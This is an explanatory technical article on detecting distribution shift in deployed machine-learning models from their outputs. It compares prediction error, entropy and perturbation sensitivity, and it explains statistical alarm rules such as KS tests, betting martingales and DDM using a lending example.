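# Detecting distribution shift from a deployed model's outputs: prediction error, entropy and perturbation sensitivity

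## What a model's outputs can reveal about a change in its data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model receives in use and the data used to train or validate it. When this happens, the model usually keeps returning answers in the same format, but some of them may now be wrong. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that well-designed software gives a warning when it receives an unexpected input, while machine-learning systems tend to fail silently.

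Comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes would expose the problem, but outcomes often arrive late. Suppose a lender assesses loan applications with a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. The classifier reads an applicant's income, debts and credit history and returns the probabilities of repayment and default. The lender learns which prediction was right only after the borrower has had time to miss payments. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. FICO, which produces a widely used US credit score, tracks defaults over 12 months, counting borrowers who fall 90 or more days behind. Delinquencies can take longer to appear. According to *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, an analysis by the CFPB, the US consumer-finance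 regulator, about 8 percent of credit cards issued in 2016 had become delinquent after about four years, while cards issued in 2022 reached that level in under two. The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The lender has the model's output for every application immediately. It can compare the outputs from its latest batch of applications (the live window) with outputs from a period when it knew the model worked (the reference data).

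### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct label. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models what students know, uses this identity to classify shifts by which part changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Some inputs become more or less common, but a given input still has the same correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Pedestrians look darker at night, but their correct label is still "pedestrian".

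Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Some classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class are distributed as before. For example, more of a doctor's patients have flu during flu season, but flu causes the same symptoms as usual.

Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct label for a given input changes. In the pure case, P(X) does not change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a deliberate form, in which spammers and fraudsters change their methods to get past a filter. The shift can also be unintentional. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) found that the delinquency rate on US car loans to borrowers with subprime credit scores rose from 12 percent in late 2019 to 15 percent in late 2023. Pandemic relief had lifted many people out of the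 subprime range, so the same scores now belonged to a different set of borrowers, and P(Y|X) had changed for any model that reads only the score. When everyone's score was held at its 2019 value, the 2023 rate was about 10 percent.

Real shifts are seldom of only one type. The share of Americans with subprime scores also fell, from about 23 to 18 percent, so P(X) changed as well as P(Y|X). *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the flu as another example. An epidemic changes how many people are ill, and mutations and partly effective vaccines change what the illness looks like. The pure types are still useful to distinguish because they affect a model's outputs differently, and one type doesn't affect them at all.

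### Three signals and what each requires

Prediction error is the share of predictions that are wrong, or a finer score of how far the predicted probabilities were from the outcomes. It can't be calculated until the labels arrive, so the lender's error figure for this month describes loans granted a year or more ago.

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both are equally probable. It needs no labels and can be computed from the same pass that produces the prediction. That pass also gives the model's confidence, which is its highest class probability.

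Perturbation sensitivity is how much a prediction changes when someone alters the input slightly without changing its correct label, for instance by rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred dollars. A simple version is the flip rate, the share of these alterations that change the predicted label. Measuring sensitivity doesn't require labels either, but the model has to run once on the original input and once on each altered copy. Someone also has to choose alterations that don't change the correct label.

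Of the three measures, only prediction error compares the model's outputs with the correct answers. Entropy and perturbation sensitivity describe how the model behaves, and a model can be very confident while being wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) lists this overconfidence among the reasons not to use a neural network's raw output scores to detect failures.

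### From outputs back to inputs

If the lender doesn't change its model, the model is a fixed function f that maps an input X to an output f(X). The same distribution of applications, P(X), then produces the same distribution of outputs, so if the distribution of f(X) has changed, P(X) must have changed too. The same reasoning applies to entropy and confidence, and to the flip rate if the lender generates its small alterations in the same way each time. It doesn't apply if the lender has retrained the model, because retraining can change the distribution of outputs even when the applicants haven't changed. The difference must also be larger than chance would produce between two finite batches.

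The inputs can change while the distribution of outputs stays the same, because many different inputs lead to the same output. If a model gives a 5 percent probability of default both to high earners with heavy debts and to modest earners with few debts, replacing the second group of applicants with the first changes no output statistic. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge such cases but speculate that exact cancellation is very unlikely without an adversary.

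A more common problem is that a shift leaves only a faint signal, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the inputs are unchanged. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, altered the patient mix for a chest X-ray classifier and ran a detector that used the images as well as the model's outputs. The detector caught a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30 percent. The researchers could not explain the difference.

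Label shift, a change in how common each class is, affects a model's outputs only through its inputs. If defaulters become more common and their applications differ from other people's, the mix of applications changes, and the outputs can change with it. If their applications resemble other people's, the outputs change little. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten datasets with a detector that briefly retrains part of a model and measures the effect. They scored the detector by AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random shifted batch above a random unshifted one. Guessing would score 0.5. On seven datasets, changes in class frequency gave scores of 0.92 or more. On two others, where the classes had heavily overlapping inputs, the scores stayed below 0.6.

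### Two small cases

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a month from two kinds of applicants, easy and hard. The model gives easy applicants a 5 percent probability of default and hard ones 40 percent. In the reference month there are 500 of each, and they default at exactly those rates. Both probabilities are below one half, so the model predicts "repay" for everyone, the lender grants every loan, and each default counts as a mistake. Small alterations to an application flip the predicted label one time in five for hard applicants and never for easy ones.

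| | Reference month | Case 1: defaults double | Case 2: more easy applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy / hard applicants | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 800 / 200 |
| Mean predicted default probability | 22.5% | 22.5% | 12% |
| Mean confidence | 77.5% | 77.5% | 88% |
| Mean entropy | 0.63 bits | 0.63 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Actual defaults | 225 | 450 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 55% | 88% |

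In the first case, a large local employer closes after the loans have gone out. Default rates double, to 10 percent among easy applicants and 80 percent among hard ones. The application forms are the same as in the reference month, so the model's outputs are too, and every label-free row of the table stays the same while accuracy drops by 22.5 points. No other label-free statistic would detect the change either. As Solozobov explains, any label-free monitor computes a function of X, and if P(X) has not changed, neither has the distribution of that function.

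The change would have shown in the model's outputs if defaults had doubled through label shift, with defaulters and repayers each looking as before. The extra defaulters would have had applications typical of defaulters, so the month would have had about 613 hard applicants instead of 500, and mean entropy would have risen to about 0.71 bits.

Both studies used real data to test the case that outputs cannot reveal, in which the labels change but the inputs do not. Solozobov took 1.37 million loans from the US platform Lending Club and flipped up to a quarter of the default labels in a given year. The model's scores, entropy and confidence did not change at all. None of these is calculated from the labels, so the result mainly confirms that the test was set up correctly. Nguyen and colleagues relabelled their ten datasets heavily enough to lower accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine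 of the ten, their detector's score stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. In the tenth, relabelling had also slightly changed the inputs, and the detector picked up that change.

In the second case, the lender advertises to safer borrowers, and the number of easy applicants rises from 500 to 800. Confidence goes up, and entropy and the flip rate go down. A monitor that flags any change will raise an alert, even though the model now makes 120 mistakes instead of 225.

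A formula that Nguyen and colleagues prove accounts for both cases. Let r(x, y) be how common a case with input x and label y is now, divided by how common it was in the reference data, and let ℓ be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. As long as every kind of case that occurs now also occurred in the reference data, then

fall in accuracy = average over the reference data of (r − 1) × ℓ

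Only the cases that the model gets wrong contribute to the fall in accuracy. In the reference month, mistakes on easy applicants made up 2.5 percent of all loans and mistakes on hard ones 20 percent. In the first case the mistakes, all of them defaults, become twice as common, so accuracy falls by (2 − 1) × 22.5 = 22.5 points. In the second case easy applicants become 1.6 times as common and hard ones 0.4 times as common, so accuracy rises by 0.6 × 20 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 10.5 points. Output statistics also respond to shifts among the many inputs that the model gets right, so the size of an output change is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

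Harmless shifts occur in real data. On Adult Income, a dataset for predicting people's earnings, Nguyen and colleagues used a shift that raised accuracy by 9.4 points, and detectors based on entropy and on confidence flagged it every time. In Kore and colleagues' study of 239,235 chest X-rays from Canadian hospitals, the detector that combined images and outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports that a model for deciding on blood cultures showed no loss of performance over a year, although its data included 328 cases of COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data. Average scores can hide damage, though. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3 percent, but the scores for individual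 diseases moved more.

### Three questions to keep apart

An alarm from any of these signals invites three different questions, and the lender needs to know which one it is asking.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting a change in the data as a statistical test of whether two samples, one from before deployment and one from after, come from the same distribution. Output statistics can show that the distributions differ, but not that they are the same.

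Dolin and colleagues use a separate test for whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance. A shift that causes such a drop is harmful. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender's first case is harmful and its second is not, the reverse of what the output statistics suggest. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate or label shift, a distinction that rests on assumptions nobody can verify in practice. Determining whether performance has fallen requires either labels or assumptions about how the data can change, and there are formal limits on what can be inferred from those assumptions.

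A jump in a frozen model's error, entropy or sensitivity on new data does not mean that the privacy risk to people in its training data has changed. Membership inference uses the same three measures to try to work out whether a given record was in the training data. But the model's answers on its training records stay the same, whoever applies for a loan this month.

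## Choosing a reference and an alarm rule

Each of the three signals gives one score, s, per input: an error of 0 or 1, an entropy or a flip rate. The same methods can test whether the distribution of s has changed, whichever signal is used. An operator needs reference scores, live scores and a rule for how far apart the two sets must be to trigger an alarm.

### Reference data

Reference scores should come from data the model was not trained on. A model usually makes fewer mistakes and more confident predictions on its training examples than on new ones from the same source. If the lender used its training applications as the reference, live entropy would look high from the first day, even with no shift.

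Rabanser and colleagues fitted their models to training images but compared shifted images only with held-out ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues did the same with 2,000 chest X-rays or 1,000 retinal images in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024). They recommend a small reference set that represents the data on which the model was validated.

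The reference must also cover the same kinds of cases as the live data. A reference limited to granted loans would leave out the applicants the lender rejects. For entropy and flip rates, the better reference is every application from a period when the model worked.

If traffic is seasonal, the reference should come from the same season. If many students apply for loans in September, a reference from March will make every September look like a shift. The lender can compare this September with last September, as long as it hasn't retrained the model in between. A reference drawn from the whole year doesn't fix the problem, because any single month differs from the yearly mix. Daily and weekly cycles cause the same problem, so a window should span whole days or weeks.

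Most tests also assume the scores are independent. A mammography exam has four images of one patient, and counting them as four patients would overstate the evidence. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore sampled whole exams. Streams where neighbouring inputs resemble each other are harder to handle, and Rabanser and colleagues left them as an open problem.

### Window length and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

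The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is a common way to compare two batches of scores. For every value z, it takes the share of reference scores at or below z and the share of live scores at or below z. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. With n reference scores and m live ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5 percent level when

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

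With 1,000 reference scores, the threshold is about 0.14 for a window of 100 and 0.06 for a window of 1,000. Suppose easy applicants make up 57 percent of the lender's live window, up from 50 percent of the reference. Easy applicants all have the same low entropy, so D is 0.07. A window of 100 raises no alarm, but a window of 1,000 does, even though the change would raise accuracy by about 2.5 points. As both samples grow, the threshold approaches zero, so any real difference eventually sets off an alarm.

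One remedy is to require a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of the data-checking tool DataEval, describes a cruder method. One of the tool's tests treats any batch of more than 75 items as if it had 75, so that only a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations or more triggers an alarm.

Short windows, by contrast, miss real shifts. Long windows also take longer to fill, and they dilute a recent change. If the lender's applicants change three days before the end of the month, the change affects only about a tenth of that month's window. In Rabanser and colleagues' image experiments, a window of 1,000 images was enough to detect 84 percent of shifts that affected every image, but only 54 percent of shifts that affected one image in ten.

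Tests also differ in which changes they detect best. The KS test is most sensitive to changes in the middle of the distribution. DataEval recommends the Anderson-Darling test for changes in the tails and warns that the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, misses changes in spread that don't move the median.

### Why repeated tests fail

A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time it runs. A lender that runs one every day should expect 0.05 × 365, or about 18, false alarms a year. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one in the first 30 days would be 79 percent. In practice the tests share a reference, and one that is unrepresentative by chance will keep setting off false alarms, so they tend to cluster. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test repeated without end will eventually raise a false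 alarm even if the model is stable.

The lender could divide the 5 percent among the year's 365 tests, a method called a Bonferroni correction. This would raise the KS threshold for a window of 1,000 from 0.06 to about 0.10, and the guarantee would still last only a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that such corrections are too conservative when the tests depend on one another, as they do when windows overlap.

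### Testing by betting

Another approach is to let evidence build up over time in the form of a bettor's winnings. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the average score has moved away from its reference value, μ0. After each new score s, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(s − μ0)

The bettor chooses λ before seeing the score, using a positive value to bet that scores have risen and a negative value to bet that they have fallen. λ must be close enough to zero that the wealth can never become negative. If the average is still μ0, the expected multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability that the operator will accept, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5 percent.

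This rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. In a fair game, the average final wealth over many runs can't be more than the starting wealth of 1. If more than one run in 20 reached 20, the average would be above 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. This is a case of Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every input, whereas such repeated checks would invalidate an ordinary test.

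In an idealised run, let μ0 = 0.30 and λ = 1, and suppose that after a shift every score is 0.45. Each score multiplies the wealth by 1.15. The wealth is 18.8 after 21 scores and 21.6 after 22, which sets off the alarm.

Real scores vary, which slows the growth. If they alternate between 0.05 and 0.85, the average is still 0.45, but each pair multiplies the wealth by only 0.75 × 1.55 = 1.16, and the alarm comes at step 40. Larger bets may not help. With λ = 3, the constant scores would trigger an alarm at step 9, but each alternating pair would multiply the wealth by 0.25 × 2.65 = 0.66, so the wealth would shrink toward zero even though the scores had shifted. Practical methods therefore adjust λ as they go, using only past scores.

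Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, used betting to monitor camera images from a simulated aircraft as it taxied down a runway. A neural network guessed which of two images was more recent, and the wealth from betting on its guesses grew when they were right. Without a shift, the guesses could be right only half the time on average. They raised an alarm when the wealth reached 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent.

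The same game can also estimate the average score as data arrive. The bettor plays a separate game against each possible average and rules out that average if the wealth in its game reaches 1/α. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a range that, with probability at least 1 − α, contains the true average at every step. An ordinary confidence interval gives that guarantee only for a sample size fixed in advance. The lender can raise an alarm only once the whole live range lies above the reference range by more than a chosen tolerance, so trivial changes are unlikely ever to trigger one. Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this rule to prediction error. The betting method assumes that the live average is constant, so they use a different kind of bound when it may drift.

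### Conformal test martingales

The simple betting rule needs the true reference average, and the lender has only an estimate. If the estimate is 0.30 and the true value is 0.31, small bets on a rise make money even when nothing has changed. A rule that adjusts its bets based on past scores will start making those bets and eventually raise a false alarm.

Conformal test martingales avoid the problem by betting on ranks. A martingale is a process, like wealth in a fair game, whose expected next value equals its current one. For each new score, the method calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of earlier scores that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average exactly one half, whatever the distribution of the scores. The method multiplies its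 wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each score, where ε has the same role as λ. If every new score were higher than nearly all the earlier ones, p would be close to 0, and with ε = −1 the wealth would reach 20 in eight steps.

In the original version, each new score joins the reference after it is ranked. After a shift, the reference fills up with shifted scores, and later ones stop looking unusual. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference fixed instead. This brings back the estimation problem, because if the reference scores happen to be low, ordinary live scores will rank high for as long as the monitor runs. To compensate, the method subtracts a margin from each bet's return, based on how wrong the reference could plausibly be. With 1,000 reference scores and 95 percent confidence, a standard version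 of this margin cancels any gain from an average rank within 0.043 of one half. The guarantee is also weaker. If the operator allows a 5 percent chance of a bad reference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm given a good one, the overall chance of a false alarm can be as high as 9.75 percent.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to do without the fee. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. They prove that, without a shift, the chance that live score number t falls into gap j is

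(1 + number of earlier live scores in gap j) / (n + t)

If several scores have already fallen in a gap, it is probably wide, and more scores are likely to fall there. Betting against these exact probabilities keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at α. In all the synthetic tests from Shaer and colleagues' paper, this method reached an 80 percent detection rate sooner than their method did. Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed reference size limits the power of every method that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

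A bet on high or low ranks can miss some large changes. Suppose a model becomes more certain about half its inputs and less certain about the other half. The average rank of its entropy scores may stay at one half, so the bettor wins nothing. Kuang and Xia handle this by splitting the money between a bet on direction and a bet on whether scores are moving towards the extremes or the middle. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, a guide to the open-source library MAPIE, offers a similar choice between a "jumper" method, which reacts mainly to one-sided changes, and a "plug-in" method, which can detect more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs drastic shifts that leave the p-values perfectly uniform, so no conformal test martingale can detect them, whatever its betting strategy.

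Ordinary conformal martingales also react to harmless shifts. To reduce these alarms, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and weights the reference scores to match. If the lender's applicants become younger, the scores of young people in the reference count for more. An alarm then means either that there is concept shift or that the weights can't account for the new inputs. The method needs labels because its scores measure the gap between predictions and actual outcomes.

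On data from a US survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a shift that made the model's prediction intervals contain the true value more often. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one adapted and did not. In their tests of concept shift on three datasets, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 observations on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test of error. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so the weights prevent needless alarms but don't speed up detection.

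The first four versions of the paper incorrectly stated that the weighted p-values were independent in general. A counterexample with three observations disproves this. The corrected theorem requires that each new observation depend only on which values came before it, not on their order. The covariate-shift setting in the experiments meets that condition.

### Shifts after a long quiet period

A model may work normally for months before a shift, and a bettor tends to lose money during that time. In the earlier example with μ0 = 0.30 and λ = 1, suppose the scores alternate between 0.10 and 0.50 before the shift. Their average is 0.30, but each pair multiplies the wealth by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so after 100 scores the wealth is 0.13. If every score then becomes 0.45, the alarm takes 37 steps instead of 22. After 1,000 alternating scores, it takes 168.

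*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the starting money among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor holds its share in cash until its turn, so the one that begins just after the shift has lost nothing on earlier observations. The shares add up to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. In a simulation where the average score rose by one standard deviation, Shaer and colleagues' method had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. The new method's delay grew by only about two to four observations each time the period before the shift became 2.7 times longer. The new method was also faster on photographs, with predictive entropy as the score. After 8,000 clean images, it detected the shift within 51 corrupted images, compared with 245 for the older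 method.

Liu and colleagues prove that any detector that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm must take longer to detect a shift the later the shift occurs, even if it knows the distributions before and after the shift in advance.

An operator who can accept occasional false alarms can instead use an e-detector, described in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), which starts a new one-dollar bet at every step. Without a shift, the bets can't return more on average than was put in, so reaching an alarm threshold of $20,000 takes at least 20,000 inputs on average. A lender with 1,000 applications a month would therefore wait an average of at least 20 months for its first false alarm. A false alarm will happen eventually, but the monitor doesn't have to become less sensitive over time.

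### Comparing outputs with inputs

Most of the early evidence on which scores to monitor comes from tests on single batches. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues built on black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola had proposed for label shift. This method uses a classifier's outputs as a compact summary of its inputs. Rabanser and colleagues compared it with methods that use the inputs directly, testing on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They simulated shift by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing examples of one class, and creating adversarial images designed to fool the classifier. Each change affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the relevant images.

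The output-based method ran a KS test on the predicted probability of each of the ten classes. Each test used a significance level of 0.5 percent to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. The table shows the share of shifts that each of the main methods detected at different window sizes.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
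| Class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted labels only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Pixels compressed by an untrained network | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Class probabilities did best at every sample size in the table and carried much more information than the predicted labels alone, but they revealed fewer than half the shifts in a window of 100. Faint noise went undetected 90 percent of the time even with 10,000 images. The test also found a difference between the standard MNIST training and test sets, which were supposed to be alike. The digit 6 had a slightly different angle in the two sets, which did not harm the classifier.

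Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a method that would work with smaller windows and large references. They used 49,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to set ten entropy cutoffs. For example, at least 40 percent of ordinary images should fall below one of the cutoffs. The detector measures what share of a live window falls below each cutoff and adds up the shortfalls. With a standard image classifier, ResNet50, and a window of 50, it achieved an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.87 for the KS test on class probabilities. The KS test caught up in windows of 500 or more. The cutoffs also save time, because the detector doesn't need to revisit the reference data. In a simulation with a million reference images, each check took less than a thousandth of a second, while the KS test took 95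 seconds.

The method counts only shortfalls in certainty, so it would not raise an alarm over a rise in the number of easy applicants. It would also miss a shift that made the model confidently wrong.

Later work on medical images found that neither outputs nor inputs are best for detecting every shift. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the KS test on class probabilities with tests on image features, which are numerical summaries that a separate neural network extracts from each image. The output test was better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, of which the feature tests found fewer than half on average, but it was worse at detecting changes in the images. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, the output test detected the shift in 25 percent of trials with 250 exams, while nearly all the feature tests did so in at least 80 percent. The output test also detected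 fewer than 5 percent of changes in the proportion of male and female patients in chest X-ray data. A detector that combined both kinds of test found more than 80 percent of nearly every type of shift with 1,000 images. These rates cover all shifts, including those that leave the model's accuracy unchanged.

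## Tracking prediction error when true outcomes arrive

Of the three signals, only prediction error responds directly to concept shift, as when the local employer closed and default rates doubled. But the lender can't measure it until loans finish and their outcomes are known. An error rate calculated from 100 finished loans has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a rise of 2 or 3 points won't stand out until many more loans have finished. Late labels also delay detection. In tests reported in *What Changed?* (2026), a detector caught concept shift at 1,300 samples when labels were immediate, at 2,300 when they came 1,000 samples late and at 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Late labels didn't affect the detection of input changes, which needs no labels.

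*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that fires when precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5 percent. When labels arrived immediately, the detector fired soon after the model began to deteriorate. When they arrived a month late, it never fired, but the simulation covered only about 33 days.

Labels that arrive after a long delay can already be out of date. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the delay with how long a drift takes. If the delay is twice as long as the drift, a new relation between inputs and labels has fully replaced the old one before the label arrives.

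### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple alarm rule for error rates, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After input number i, it calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation:

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then has two thresholds:

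- a warning, when p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- an alarm, when p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

The method starts collecting new examples when the warning occurs. If an alarm follows, it trains a new model on those examples alone. If the error falls again without reaching the alarm level, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

Suppose a model has made mistakes on 10 percent of its first 1,000 inputs, and this is its lowest point so far. Then s is about 0.0095, the warning level is 0.119 and the alarm level is about 0.128. The error rate on new inputs then jumps to 20 percent. If the mistakes are evenly spaced, the warning comes after about 106 more inputs and the alarm after about 240. The running error rate is only 11.9 percent when the alarm comes, because it includes the first 1,000 inputs. If the same jump came after 10,000 inputs, the alarm would come after about 640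 more.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three kinds of model on eight artificial datasets whose classification rule changed every 1,000 examples. On one of them, a neural network's final error was 0.2 percent with DDM and 35.1 percent without it. Perceptrons, which are simple linear models, gained little and sometimes did slightly worse. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4 percent on the last day of data, compared with 18.7 percent for a tree trained on everything. An exhaustive search for the best training period did no better than DDM. On census data collected at a single point in time, DDM raised no alarms.

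These results mainly show that DDM is useful for deciding when to retrain. They are weaker evidence that its alarms are accurate on real data, because nobody knows whether or when the electricity market changed. DDM also checks a fixed threshold after every input, so it has no limit on false alarms over a long run.

In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) replaced the full history with a window that changes length, so that old data does not gain more and more weight. Their method, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points, and drops the older part if the average errors of the two differ by more than chance would explain. The window therefore grows while the error is stable and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà also prove bounds on the rates of false and missed alarms. The software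 itself adds a small delay. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examined a version that runs the test only once every 32 inputs, and put the average delay for large, sudden changes at about 23 inputs.

Both methods also react to changes in class frequency. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5 percent of class A and 30 percent of class B. If class B grows from 20 to 50 percent of inputs, the overall error rises from 10 to 17.5 percent, even though the error rate on each class is unchanged. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) treats such alarms as spurious and recommends tracking accuracy on each true class separately. On the same Australian electricity data, a frozen model's overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.45 with class frequency. Its accuracies on the two classes had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12, small enough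 to be due to chance.

Whether such an alarm is spurious depends on what the operator wants to know. A rise in error from 10 to 17.5 percent means the model is making more mistakes, whatever the cause. Per-class error rates can also miss a harmful change. The lender's model predicts "repay" for everyone, so its error rate stays at 100 percent for defaulters and 0 percent for repayers even when default rates double.

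### Alarms for harmful shifts only

The confidence-sequence rule that Podkopaev and Ramdas use raises an alarm only for a rise in error larger than a chosen tolerance, ε. They state it in terms of risk, the average of a loss that the operator chooses, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If U is the upper confidence bound on the reference risk and L is the lower end of the confidence sequence for the live risk, the alarm comes when

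L > U + ε

If the live risk is within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. Setting each bound's chance of error to 2.5 percent therefore keeps the chance of ever getting a false alarm to at most 5 percent. The same rule works for any loss with a fixed range, including the Brier score, the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

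This protection makes the monitor less sensitive than the tolerance suggests. Suppose the lender measured its 22.5 percent error on 1,000 reference loans and set a tolerance of 5 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, adds 4.3 points for uncertainty about the reference, so L has to pass 31.8 percent to raise an alarm. If the true error settled at 30 percent, the monitor would probably never raise one. Bounds that account for the variability of the losses are tighter, and in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, such bounds reduced the margin to about 2.5 points with 1,000 reference cases.

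If the data keep drifting, L applies to the average risk since monitoring began, not the current risk, so a long period of good performance can delay the alarm, as it does in DDM.

In one image experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then fed it altered ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently trigger an alarm, but moving them sideways or up and down did, though to a person this is arguably the mildest change. In a second experiment, the model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph and made a mistake if the set left out the right label. Only the heaviest of three densities of artificial fog consistently triggered an alarm.

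They also compared their approach with conformal test martingales, using scores based on the true labels. In one simulation a class slowly grew from 10 to 45 percent of the data, which did little harm. In another it grew from 50 to 85 percent, which did a lot of harm. The martingales behaved similarly in both.

### Adding generated labels to a few true ones

When true labels are scarce, a second model can label the remaining inputs, but its mistakes will bias the error estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the true labels to remove that bias. At each step they estimate the risk as

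B + η × (A − C)

where

- A is the average loss on the unlabelled inputs, scored against generated labels
- B is the average loss on the labelled inputs, scored against true labels
- C is the average loss on those same labelled inputs, scored against generated labels.

The number η sets the weight of the generated labels. Suppose η = 1, A is 18 percent, B is 24 percent and C is 20 percent. Measured against the second model's labels, the deployed model's error is 2 points higher on the labelled batch than on the much larger unlabelled one. The labelled batch was probably a little harder than usual, so the method subtracts 2 points from B to give an estimate of 22 percent.

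A and C have the same expected value, however poor the generated labels are, so their difference averages zero and the estimate is unbiased. If the losses computed from generated labels tend to rise and fall with the true losses, the correction also removes some of the random variation in B. The method sets η from earlier data, giving the generated labels more weight when their losses have followed the true ones closely.

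Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule and prove the same limit on false alarms. The guarantee requires at least one true label at every step, and the labelled and unlabelled inputs must be random draws from the same distribution. They call it assumption-free because it requires nothing of the second model. A loan that finishes today provides a true label for the month when the lender granted it, so generated labels can't shorten the lender's wait. For steps without any true labels, Zhang and colleagues use a label-free bound, which needs an assumption about how often its substitute for the loss is wrong.

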